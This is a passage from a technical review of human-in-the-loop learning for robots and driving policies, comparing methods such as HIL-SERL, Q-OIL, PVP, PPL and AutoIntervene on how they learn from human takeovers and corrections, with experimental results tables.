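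*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which rewards the robot only when a separate network detects from the camera images that the task is complete. The system stores experience in two replay buffers, which are collections of past steps that training draws on repeatedly. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and also receives the corrections. The other stores all the steps from practice, both corrections and the learner's own. Half of each batch comes from each buffer, so corrections come up more often than the learner's steps, much as in Intervention Weighted Regression. But the policy doesn't have to copy the corrections. If its own way of inserting a plug works better, that way will get higher values.

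Most of the HIL-SERL policies trained for 1 to 2.5 hours on the real robot and then succeeded in every test, though fitting a timing belt took 6 hours of training. Imitation learning with the same number of human episodes succeeded 29% of the time at inserting a memory card, 95% at clipping in a cable and 2% at fitting the timing belt. The reinforcement learning policies were also 1.8 times as fast on average. An imitator tends to copy the human's pace, while reinforcement learning favors speed because the discount factor $\gamma$ makes an early success worth more than a late one.

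The comparison is fair in terms of human data, but HIL-SERL also learned from hours of the robot's own practice and needed a reliable success detector for each task. A team that can't build such a detector, or can't let its robot fail repeatedly, has good reason to stay with imitation.

#### A bonus that could teach the wrong thing

By 2026, researchers had turned to the question of how strongly a reinforcement learner should trust human corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives each human step a small bonus $b$ on top of the task reward, so the learner is more likely to try what the human did. With ordinary updates, the bonus would also spread back to the mistake that led to the takeover, and the robot could learn to make mistakes so that a human would take over.

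Q-OIL prevents this by learning two values. $Q_{\text{task}}$ uses only the task reward, while the value that guides the policy is

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

with $b = 0$ for the learner's own steps. The future part of the sum never contains a bonus, so the bonus stays with the human's actions. It also loses influence as takeovers become rare. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods. RECAP, a procedure for large vision-language-action policies, likewise uses reinforcement learning to combine demonstrations, the robot's own runs and corrections.

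The table summarizes how the main methods use each part of a run:

| Method | Learner acting well | Just before the takeover | Correction | After handback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | discard | discard | copy | discard |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | copy, low weight | copy, low weight | copy, high weight | copy, low weight |
| Expert Intervention Learning | keep cost low | make cost high | prefer the human's action | keep cost low |
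| Sirius | copy, low weight | weight zero | copy, high weight | copy, low weight |
| RLIF | reward 0 | −1 on the last step | reward 0 | reward 0 |
| HIL-SERL | judge by task success | judge by task success | judge by task success, draw more often | judge by task success |

### Starting again or continuing

After each round, a team can continue training the latest policy or go back to the original model and train it on everything collected so far. Continuing is quicker, so the supervisor soon sees whether a correction worked. But if the new training uses mostly new data, the policy may lose skills it had before. After 50 corrections on inserting the pod, for example, a robot might get worse at picking it up. Continuing also carries over any damage a bad round did to the weights.

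After each round of corrections for their dexterous hands, Zhu and colleagues retrain for 30,000 update steps, always starting from the same public vision-language-action model. If a batch of corrections is bad, they can delete it and retrain, and it won't affect the new policy. Sirius also starts a new policy each round, and the robot keeps working with the old one during training, so less time is lost waiting. Wu and colleagues got the best policy for their two-armed robot by training a network from scratch at the end. This is some evidence for starting again, but it comes from only one robot.

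Restarting training protects old skills only if the old data are still available, but limited storage can force some to be deleted. Liu and colleagues capped the memory at 500 runs, about 15% of the runs from one simulated task and 30% of those from the other. Deleting the runs with the fewest human steps matched or beat keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. This method kept the runs with many corrections, which were probably the most varied. Deleting the oldest runs, the newest runs or a random selection worked less well.

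Collecting data in more rounds does not always improve the policy. Mandlekar and colleagues compared three rounds with one large round containing the same number of human steps. They found no significant difference on the threading task, but success on the coffee task was about 7% lower with one round. A longer task has more points where the policy can fail, and it reaches some of them only after learning to get past the earlier ones.

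### How much of each batch should be new

If corrections make up too little of the training weight, the policy barely changes. If they make up too much, the policy trains repeatedly on the same few recoveries and too little on the normal task. In Liu and colleagues' tests on two simulated tasks, performance was best when corrections made up half of the training weight, and worse when their share was larger or smaller. Giving corrections extra weight also made a large difference in Han and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a robot hand.

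Drawing half of the training samples from corrections is a reasonable first guess, but the best share probably depends on how many corrections there are. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) draws two old samples for every new one. In its first round, an average task had about 66 seconds of corrections and 977 seconds of demonstrations, so each second of correction counted roughly seven times as much as a second of demonstration. Zhu and colleagues also reserve a fixed share of each batch for the latest corrections. Under such a scheme, a correction loses its extra weight when the next round begins and it joins the old data. This focuses training on the current policy's mistakes, but an earlier mistake could return.

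### Conflicting strategies and stray movements

Suppose a learner always reaches around the left side of a bottle, while the operator prefers the right. If the policy predicts a single movement and trains with squared error, it learns the average of 10 centimeters to the left and 10 to the right, which is straight ahead into the bottle. Giving the human's steps more weight moves the average to the right. With a weight of 9 to 1, the policy aims 8 centimeters to the right, which may still not clear the bottle. Methods that copy both the learner and the human are especially prone to this problem.

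Policies that can represent several solutions, such as diffusion policies, avoid averaging them, but they might still switch from one to another halfway through. Teegavarapu and colleagues found such conflicts in their recordings, where the trained policies often favored different actions from the human's in the same states, apparently because they had settled on another solution, such as grasping from the other side. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a method that always imitates the actions in a mixed buffer keeps pulling the policy between different ways of acting, even after the policy has improved. A simple precaution is to ask operators to continue the robot's approach when it can still work.

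A policy shouldn't copy the movements that realign the operator's hand with the robot's, because they aren't part of the task. Aligning the hands before the takeover, as Zhu and colleagues do, keeps most of these movements out of the recording. In an existing recording, one can cut the start of each correction up to the point where the two poses match. But cutting too much may remove the quick reaction that saved the run. As a compromise, Expert Intervention Learning can mark the states at the start of a correction as bad while still learning the human's response to them.

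### How long a correction should last

After rescuing the pod, a person can hand back control at once or go on to close the lid. If they go on, the computer records good human actions, but for a part of the task that the learner could already do. Tang and Zhi argue that this extra data dilutes the correction. If 4 seconds of rescue are followed by 12 seconds of routine work, only a quarter of the new samples concern the problem.

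Their system, AutoIntervene, decides both when to call the operator and when to resume:

1. It stores camera features and the actions that followed for every moment in the training data.
2. While the policy is in control, the system compares the current view and the policy's planned actions with similar stored moments from the same phase of the task. After two poor matches in a row, the operator gets control.
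3. During the correction, the policy keeps planning in the background. The system now compares its plans with the entire memory, because the operator may have moved the task forward.
4. After two good matches in a row, the policy resumes. As in LazyDAgger, the standard for handing back control is stricter than the one for calling the operator.

Like HG-DAgger, AutoIntervene trains only on demonstrations and corrections. It keeps corrections only from successful runs, and it stores each correction as a separate recording so that no training example begins with the policy's actions and ends with the human's.

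Tang and Zhi tested it on seven real two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box, with 25 trials of each final policy. The alternatives were manual switching, as in HG-DAgger, and ten more full demonstrations per task:

| Added data | Extra human control time per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.9% |
| Ten full demonstrations | about 466 s | 56.0% |
| Two rounds, manual switching | 179.9 s | 68.6% |
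| Two rounds, AutoIntervene | 122.9 s | 80.0% |

Manual corrections outperformed demonstrations with less than 40% as much human control time. This is good evidence for using human takeovers on current robots, though these times don't include the time people spent watching the robot.

AutoIntervene's further gain of 11 points is 20 more successes in 175 trials. Shorter corrections probably don't explain all of it. When the task was packing a towel in a box, AutoIntervene used more control time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) but succeeded more often (84% against 60%). AutoIntervene also determined when each correction began, and better timing may have mattered as much as shorter corrections. Cutting the last part of each manual correction and retraining would separate the two effects.

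Corrections can also be too short. Tang and Zhi's policy predicts 100 actions at a time, or about 3.3 seconds of movement. A 2-second correction can't fill a training example of that length, so the software has to pad it or leave it out.

Long corrections cause a different problem in reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, because the learner's value estimates then become too high. The robot may assign a high value to the position where it got stuck, even though only the human could have succeeded from there. The researchers found that policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

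## Driving research that adopted human takeovers

Driving researchers who built on HG-DAgger mostly kept the rule that a person can take full control at any moment, but they changed what the learner learns from a takeover. HG-DAgger copies the human's actions and ignores the learner's. Most later driving methods also treat a takeover as evidence that the learner was about to do something bad. Researchers have tested these methods mainly in simulators. A few teams have also trained real vehicles this way, and in 2026 one team trained a driving model on thousands of takeovers from cars on public roads.

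### A human at the wheel of a simulator

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) introduced HACO, which learns from takeovers and partial demonstrations in simulated traffic. To discourage the learner from relying on human help, HACO limits how much it can exploit that help, which also makes takeovers rarer. Training was safer than with ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation, but the finished policies drove slowly and kept yielding at intersections. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the corrections contained a lot of braking. HG-DAgger's data could be similarly skewed, although its initial demonstrations at least show driving at normal speed.

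Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), first presented in 2023, learns from both actions at a takeover: what the human did and what the learner would have done. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the human's action $a_h$ a high value and the learner's rejected action $a_n$ a low one. With 1 and −1 as the two values, training minimizes

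$$\lvert Q(s,a_h) - 1\rvert^2 + \lvert Q(s,a_n) + 1\rvert^2$$

over the steps under human control. Steps without a takeover get no label. Their values come from the steps that follow, through the same kind of update as in RLIF but with the reward left out. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values. People have used the method with several control devices, including for driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

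RLIF can learn from a clumsy supervisor because it only penalizes takeovers, whereas PVP's positive labels are appropriate only if the human acts well. PVP's update can also pass part of a correction's high value back to the mistake before it, which might cause the problem that Q-OIL was designed to avoid.

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (2023), Wu, Huang and colleagues tried to make such learning less dependent on skilled supervisors. In their experiments, 40 people supervised a simulated car using a steering wheel. A person who took over had full control, but training gave more weight to actions that improved more on the policy's own choice, according to the learned value estimates. The weights shrank as the policy matured. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervisors need no particular expertise. However, the weights are only as reliable as the value estimates, which are likely to be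 poor early in training, when the weights are largest.

Skill also made little difference in *Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which people used a keyboard to correct driving policies in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers trained a small added network to imitate these corrections and predict when a human would take over, then blended its output with the original policy's. On the longest routes, one policy's driving score rose from 27.0 to 35.6 with corrections from experienced drivers and to 34.5 with corrections from inexperienced drivers. Shi and colleagues suggest that most people can fix the obvious errors in these simple tasks. The improved policy got further along the longest routes but broke more traffic rules. Its rule-following score fell from 0.72 to 0.65 on those routes, though it rose on shorter ones.

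### Extending one takeover to predicted states

An attentive supervisor takes over before the car is in serious danger, which keeps training safe but leaves few labels from dangerous states. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) fills this gap with states that the car would have reached without the takeover. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, who also developed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, describe the following procedure:

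1. Once a second, the computer predicts the car's path over the next 10 time steps, or one second, assuming that the learner keeps repeating its current action. The path appears on the supervisor's screen as a row of dots, green if it is safe and red if it leads to a collision.
2. If the supervisor expects a failure, they take over with a gamepad. The computer stores their actions for behavioral cloning.
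3. The computer also takes the first four predicted states and records, for each of them, that the human's action is better than the learner's.
4. The policy trains on the stored actions and on these preferences together.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 meters per second towards a stopped truck. The learner would go straight, but the supervisor takes over and steers left. The four predicted states, which the car never had to enter, are 1, 2, 3 and 4 meters closer to the truck. For each one, the dataset now records that steering left is better than going straight.

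For a predicted state $\tilde s$, the preference part of the training error is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a \mid \tilde s)$ is how likely the policy is to choose action $a$, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the policy finds both actions equally likely, the error is 0.69. If it finds the human's action ten times as likely, the error falls to 0.58. Training therefore makes the human's action more likely relative to the learner's.

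The human chose their action for the real state, though, and it may not suit the predicted ones. A slight turn might be enough to miss the truck now but too little 4 meters further on. Cai and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall compared with the human is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how wrong the invented preferences are, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and the states the learner visits. Labeling more predicted states reduces the mismatch but makes the preferences less accurate. In the driving simulator, success rose as the number of labeled states went from two to four, then leveled off and eventually fell with more labels.

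#### Results with people and with trained policies

Human supervisors took part in the main comparison, which used MetaDrive, a simulator in which the car must reach its destination through heavy traffic. Each method in the table had 10,000 time steps of training, and the policies then drove alone on new roads:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
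| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

A policy trained by behavioral cloning on 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination, while human drivers reached it 95% of the time. Training with PPL took 12 minutes.

The experiments that explain PPL's advantage used a policy trained for 20 million simulated steps as the supervisor. It took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. With this supervisor, PPL succeeded 81% of the time. Without the preference labels, success fell to 42% under the same takeover rule. Without the labels, PPL is close to HG-DAgger with early takeovers, so the preferences seem to matter more than the early warning. With human supervisors, the red dots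 may also help by serving as an alarm.

The computer made these predictions by running the simulator ahead, which is impossible on a real road. A simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well, with 78% success. Still, all of PPL's tests took place in simulation.

The table omits HG-DAgger, but *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a longer comparison on MetaDrive, with 50,000 training steps per method. HG-DAgger succeeded 30% of the time, Intervention Weighted Regression 70% and PVP 80%. HG-DAgger used about 35,000 human steps, Intervention Weighted Regression about 37,000 and PVP about 16,000. In this simulator, learning values from takeovers worked better than only copying actions and used less than half as much human driving. It is uncertain how far HG-DAgger trails the other methods, because the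 paper doesn't report how much its result varied between runs. Intervention Weighted Regression's scores of 23% and 70% in the two papers also show how much such rankings depend on the length of training.

### From simulators to a corridor and a campus

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added behavioral cloning to PVP and trained two real robots from scratch, a four-legged one and a four-wheeled delivery robot. A person supervised with a joystick for just under 7 minutes (2,000 time steps at 5 per second). Each session took less than 15 minutes, including overhead.

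In one task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 2.5 meters wide using only color and depth images. A second policy learned from about 2,000 steps of demonstrations by behavioral cloning. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Corridor test | Behavioral cloning | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
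| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar situations, such as facing a wall. In the other task, both robots had to follow a person across an empty parking lot. When the person made a sharp turn, which nobody had demonstrated in training, the four-legged robot kept following in every trial, but the cloned policy lost the person every time.

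The observations here were far richer than the seven numbers in Kelly and colleagues' 2018 vehicle test, and the people and obstacles were real. The results favor takeovers over demonstrations, but the robot tests didn't include an HG-DAgger policy, so they can't show how much the learned values added.

Li and colleagues used a larger vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Their method, H-DSAC, is a version of PVP that estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The policy received the vehicle's speed and position in its lane, distances to obstacles in 240 directions, and the next 30 checkpoints on the route.

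Training on the first route lasted 100,000 time steps, which is 2.8 hours at 10 steps per second, although the paper says about two hours. The driver could override the policy at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. They needed to do so often at first because the untrained policy's actions were close to random. HG-DAgger avoids this stage by cloning a first policy from demonstrations.

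The takeover rate fell between 10,000 and 40,000 steps as the vehicle learned to drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. Around 50,000 steps, the team introduced more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply. They declined again by 60,000 steps, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route alone. In later tests, it finished the training route and handled an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy intersection on a second route.

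This shows that a policy can learn from takeovers on a real road in an afternoon. Li and colleagues describe individual maneuvers but don't report a success rate for repeated road tests, so there is less evidence of how reliably the policy drives. In simulation, H-DSAC's 83% success rate was too close to PVP's 80% to show that the more complicated values helped.

### Takeovers by a program that knows the scene

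Carmakers can record takeovers whenever customers or test drivers use an automated system, but outside researchers have little access to these records. Two related projects therefore created artificial takeovers in CARLA and used them to improve end-to-end driving models, networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path or control commands. In both, the supervisor was a program with complete and accurate data on the road and traffic.

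In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the program took over for 2 seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed too much from the model's. The model first trained on the corrections together with the old data, as in DAgger. It then trained to prefer the program's action over its own most likely action, with an objective similar to PPL's but applied only to states the car had actually reached.

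The team tested the models on 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, which runs in closed loop, so the model's output moves the simulated car and changes the model's next inputs. Over several rounds, the share of routes completed in time and without violations rose from 25% to 41%. After one round, it was 30% with imitation alone, 33% with preferences alone and 35% with both. Progress stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing inputs, since the model received no information about whether a traffic light was red or green. When the program braked for a red light, the model was therefore given a braking label without the input that explained it.

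In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model that writes a short description of what it should do before it plans a path. These descriptions let them label the second before each takeover, for which no expert action exists. If the program took over to prevent a collision, the model learned to write an instruction to stop at once for that second as well. Its planned path for that second had no label, but the model had already learned to match its driving to its words. The model then practiced by trial and error in 2-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes.

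After three rounds, success on the same 220 routes rose from 65% to 74%. The average time to collision, which is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in, rose by 12% to about 8.1 seconds. Results from the first round show what each part contributed:

| Training | Success rate | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover data | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
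| Clearer verbal labels added | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| Labels for the second before takeover added | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Practice in reconstructed scenes added | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

Learning from the corrections alone produced nearly all of the first-round gain in success. The earlier labels, which start before the danger is acute, mainly made the car keep a larger safety margin.

The model did best when takeover data made up 20% of its training samples, and performance declined steadily as the share rose to 100%. Sirius worked best when corrections had half of the training weight, but it trained small robot policies and had far less old data to preserve than the roughly 3.1 million frames in this model's original training set.

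### Why drivers take over

The program in these experiments took over only when a fixed rule detected a problem. Human drivers take over for many other reasons. They may dislike how fast the car takes a bend, want to overtake, press a pedal by accident, or take over from habit at a junction that the car would have handled well. In a log, any of these takeovers can look the same as a rescue.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues studied such optional interventions in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026). In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a winding country road with a system that controlled only their speed. It followed the speed limits and slowed for bends. The system was designed to handle everything on the route, but participants overrode its speed for 55% of the driving time, either with the pedals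 or by changing the set speed.

HG-DAgger would treat all these interventions as signs that the car had left the permitted set, although the system was working as intended. What these drivers found acceptable depended partly on taste. An earlier road study of the same system found that most interventions reflected personal preferences and had nothing to do with traffic. Individual drivers also tended to intervene in the same few bends and leave the system alone in similar ones, so a policy that learned a general rule from one bend could easily annoy the driver in a similar one.

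Even a genuine preference is hard to infer from the recording. One driver on a real road pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing down for two lower speed limits. The system slowed the car again between presses, so the recorded speed was uneven, but the driver later said they had wanted to slow down later and more smoothly.

Schwager and colleagues therefore adjusted the pedal interventions instead of copying them directly. Their algorithm started each one up to 3 seconds earlier to allow for slow reactions. It then averaged the result with the system's original speed to soften overreactions. With the adapted system, participants intervened 23% of the time, and their average satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5. Everyone tried the original system first, so some of the improvement may reflect practice.

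The study also shows the problems with learning from every intervention regardless of its cause. The system learned from accidental inputs, and the affected drivers found the effects difficult and irritating to undo. It could also learn to drive faster than the displayed limit. That may satisfy one driver, but a carmaker that trained a shared model on such data could make a whole fleet speed. Schwager and colleagues recommend classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from interventions that a driver repeats over several trips.

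### Learning from a production fleet

The logs that Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used in *Improving While Deployed* include both ambiguous and late takeovers. Production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai drove with an end-to-end model while customers or safety testers supervised. The vehicles saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. After filtering, the team had 11,162 takeovers and about 4 million frames. Problems with following the route caused 36% of the takeovers, lane changes 34% and obstacle avoidance 22%.

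The model plans the next 6 seconds of driving, so its training target for any moment is the path the car took over the following 6 seconds. For a moment three seconds before a takeover, the first half of that path is the model's own driving and the second half is the human's correction. If the car was heading for a street cleaner and the driver swerved at the last moment, copying the path teaches the model to swerve just as late. Learning from Delayed Interventions handles late takeovers by asking supervisors how late they were, which is impractical with thousands of takeovers by ordinary drivers.

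Ren and colleagues instead construct better targets from the recordings:

1. They move the human's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds, which gives five alternative paths.
2. They add the deployed model's 32 planned paths and three random variations of each, in case the takeover was unnecessary or the earlier correction doesn't fit the road. With the recorded path, that makes 134 candidates.
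3. A separate network, the scorer, rates every candidate in the context of the scene.
4. The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target, but only in the 6 seconds before a takeover and only if its score is higher by a set margin.
5. The part of the driving model that plans paths trains on the resulting targets. The car doesn't need the scorer when it drives.

If $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, the path for a shift of $\Delta$ seconds is

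$$\tau_\Delta(s) = p(s + \Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

The subtraction makes the shifted path start at the car's current position. With a shift of 2 seconds, a swerve that would have begun after 3 seconds begins after 1 second instead. If the car's speed or heading changed too much during the 2 seconds skipped, the method discards the shifted path. Some of the remaining paths still run off the road, because a turn made earlier happens in a different place. The scorer therefore has to choose among them.

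The scorer learns that good paths resemble the recorded one when no takeover occurs in the next 6 seconds, or when a human is driving after a takeover. For the 6 seconds before a takeover, it learns to rate the recorded path lower than the alternatives. It replaced about a third of the targets in those 6 seconds. Expert Intervention Learning similarly separates accepted driving from the steps before a takeover.

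The method doesn't determine why each driver took over, so an unnecessary takeover still lowers the score of the path before it, even if the model was driving well. The model is protected in such cases because its own plans remain among the candidates and the scorer was also trained on similar driving that didn't lead to a takeover.

#### Tests in reconstructed scenes

The team tested the models in closed loop on scenes from other takeover logs. A reconstruction technique called 4D Gaussian splatting turned the recordings into three-dimensional scenes that change over time, so the simulator could show the model new camera and laser images as its car left the recorded path. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successes in 587 valid scenarios:

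| Situation | Scenarios | Deployed model | Copying the recorded paths | Refined targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.9%) | 442 (75.3%) | 479 (81.6%) |

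Training the model to copy the recorded paths helped overall, even though many corrections were late or unnecessary. Training it on the refined targets solved 37 more scenarios, half of which involved cars cutting in. In one reconstructed scene, the deployed model braked too weakly and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

The advantage over plain copying depends on the method's details. Success was 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and 73.2% without the random variations. Replacing targets more freely, without the time window and the margin, gave 79.4%.

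These tests used real scenes, but the retrained model did not drive on a real road. The surrounding traffic followed its recorded movements whatever the model did, so other drivers could not make room for the car as they might have in reality. The automated checks mainly covered collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs. A car that safely missed its turn could pass them, even though trouble following the route was the most common reason drivers took over.

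## Correcting vision-language-action policies on real robots

A robot arm that fails to fold a towel does little harm, so teams working with robot arms and hands can test a corrected policy on the real robot straight away. Since 2025, many of these teams have used human takeovers to improve vision-language-action (VLA) policies.

Large robot learning projects used human gating before vision-language-action models became common. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) wanted a robot to carry out tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it. They built an HG-DAgger interface and ran experiments on emptying bins and opening doors.

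### Why more demonstrations stop helping

A VLA policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations of a task can often do most of it but tends to fail at a few difficult moments. Further demonstrations mostly repeat the parts it can already do and rarely show how to recover when something goes wrong. *RaC* examined DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found recovery behavior in only 3.68% of the episodes. It also notes that the best specialized policies hang a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time, even after more than 5,000 demonstrations.

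DAgger's relabeling would supply the missing examples, but it is even less practical for these robots than for a car. Zhu and colleagues' robot has two arms with 7 joints each and two hands with 20 joints each, and it receives 30 commands per second. For a 30-second run, a person would have to specify

$$30 \times 30 \times 54 = 48{,}600$$

joint angles. An operator who takes over with gloves and arm trackers produces all 54 angles at once by moving naturally.

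### The usual procedure

Most teams follow a similar sequence:

1. They start from a pretrained VLA model. Several of the teams below use π0.5, an openly available model from the company Physical Intelligence.
2. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task, often 200 or more.
3. They collect corrections on the real robot through human takeovers, usually in rounds of 25 to 50 runs. (TimelyDAgger has the robot call for help instead.)
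4. They retrain the model on all the data and repeat the previous step.
5. If the policy still fails too often, some teams let the robot practice by reinforcement learning.

#### Folding clothes

*DeMaVLA* describes a system from the appliance maker Midea in which one policy folds shirts, skirts, pants and towels. The robot must take a crumpled item from a basket, spread it on a table and fold it within 5 minutes. The model first trained on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations with two-armed robots and then on 37 hours of folding data, which included corrections. The team worked through the garments in order and needed less data for each new one, from 21.9 hours for shirts down to 3.0 for towels.

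In 20 trials per garment, the policy succeeded 92.5% of the time. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, succeeded 76.3% of the time after the team fine-tuned it for folding. Towels accounted for 9 of the 13 additional successes.

The two models also differed in design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much the corrections helped. Pretraining had a large effect by itself. When the team kept the shirt-folding data the same and increased pretraining data from 500 to 5,000 hours, success on shirts rose from 55% to 100%.

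#### Five tasks with a marker

Zhu and colleagues tested their policies after each stage, which makes the effect of corrections easier to see. Their robot had to pick up a marker, pass it from one hand to the other, rotate it within one hand, pull off its cap and write a word. They began with 200 demonstrations of each task, then collected two rounds of 50 corrections for every task except rotation. Each test had 20 trials.

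Success rates for picking up, uncapping and writing reached 100% after the corrections. The success rate for passing the marker between hands started at 10%, rose to 65% after the first round and reached 70% after the second. The second increase is only one more success in 20 trials, so it may be due to chance.

To test whether ordinary demonstrations would have worked as well, the team also trained policies on 250 and 300 demonstrations. The corrected policies, with the same total number of recordings, did better on all four tasks at both sizes. But each correction took the operator about twice as long as a demonstration, so the corrected policies might not do better given equal operator time.

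Reinforcement learning then raised the success rates for passing and rotating to 100%. In this stage, the corrected policy stays fixed while a small network learns to adjust its output. The only feedback is a penalty when the operator marks a run as a failure. Rotating took 100 practice runs and passing took 150. A person still resets the scene and judges each result, but 100 runs take about 1.2 hours of work. When the team spent the same total working time on demonstrations and corrections alone, the success rate for passing the marker stayed at about 75%.

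The team probably could not have skipped the corrections. They observed that practice hardly helped a policy that succeeded less than about 20% of the time, but helped consistently once success was above about 50%. The policy for passing the marker succeeded 10% of the time, so it was probably too weak to learn from practice until corrections had improved it. Zhu and colleagues haven't studied success rates between about 20% and 50%, and these thresholds may differ for other tasks.

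#### Household tasks with a mobile robot

*I3L* gives the most direct comparison of corrections with extra demonstrations. It covers eight tasks, four of them on a real wheeled robot with two arms and a movable torso. The real-robot tasks take 83 seconds on average and have up to six stages, such as opening a drawer, picking up bread and placing it in a bowl. The operator can correct the arms, torso and base together, which matters because the base accounted for about a third of the body movements during corrections.

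For each task, the team added either 100 demonstrations or 100 runs with HG-DAgger corrections, collected in four rounds of 25. They tested each policy in 25 trials on the real robots and 250 in simulation:

| Task | Initial policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 runs with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving strawberries (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
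| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Boxing up books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |

On the four tasks with the real mobile robot, the policies succeeded in 15 of 100 trials at first, 66 with extra demonstrations and 96 with corrections. The difference of 30 successes between corrections and extra demonstrations is hard to attribute to chance, and the corrections supplied fewer new labels. However, the operator also had to watch the rest of each run, and the team has not yet measured that time.

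The two simulated tasks also tested which data to keep. Standard HG-DAgger reached 90.0% on the fridge task and 92.8% on the strawberry task. Sirius, which weights its data, reached 71.6% and 78.8%, and copying every step equally gave 88.0% and 10.8%.

That reverses the result of the earlier experiments in which keeping the learner's steps and weighting the corrections beat HG-DAgger. The reason isn't clear. In these simulations, a person decided when to intervene but a program performed the corrections, so the labels were probably cleaner than a person's, though that should have helped Sirius too. A team that adopts a weighting scheme from an older experiment should therefore compare it with plain HG-DAgger on its own robot.

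### Recovering before correcting

Suppose that a robot has caught a shirt's collar on the side of a hanger. An operator who takes over could try to work the hanger in from there, or could pull it out and start that step again. *RaC* requires the operator to start again. Its authors set two rules for collecting corrections:

1. The operator first moves the robot back to a state that it normally passes through earlier in the task (the recovery), and then completes the current step from there (the correction).
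2. The run ends as soon as the correction is complete.

In recovery, the operator gives up some progress to return the robot to a familiar state, where the policy already has plenty of training data, and the correction starts from there. If the operator instead continues from the tangled position, the correction is an example of a new skill in a situation the policy may rarely encounter again.

Backing away is also easier to learn than the step itself. The hanger fits into the collar in only a few positions, but the robot can try again from almost anywhere above the shirt. *RaC* has the operator demonstrate backing away so that the policy can learn to do it alone, while in Zhu and colleagues' system, the software moves the robot back.

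A policy that can recover gets several attempts at a difficult step. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot recovers from a failed attempt with probability $r$, its chance of eventually succeeding is

$$p + (1-p)\,r\,p + (1-p)^2 r^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1 - r(1-p)}$$

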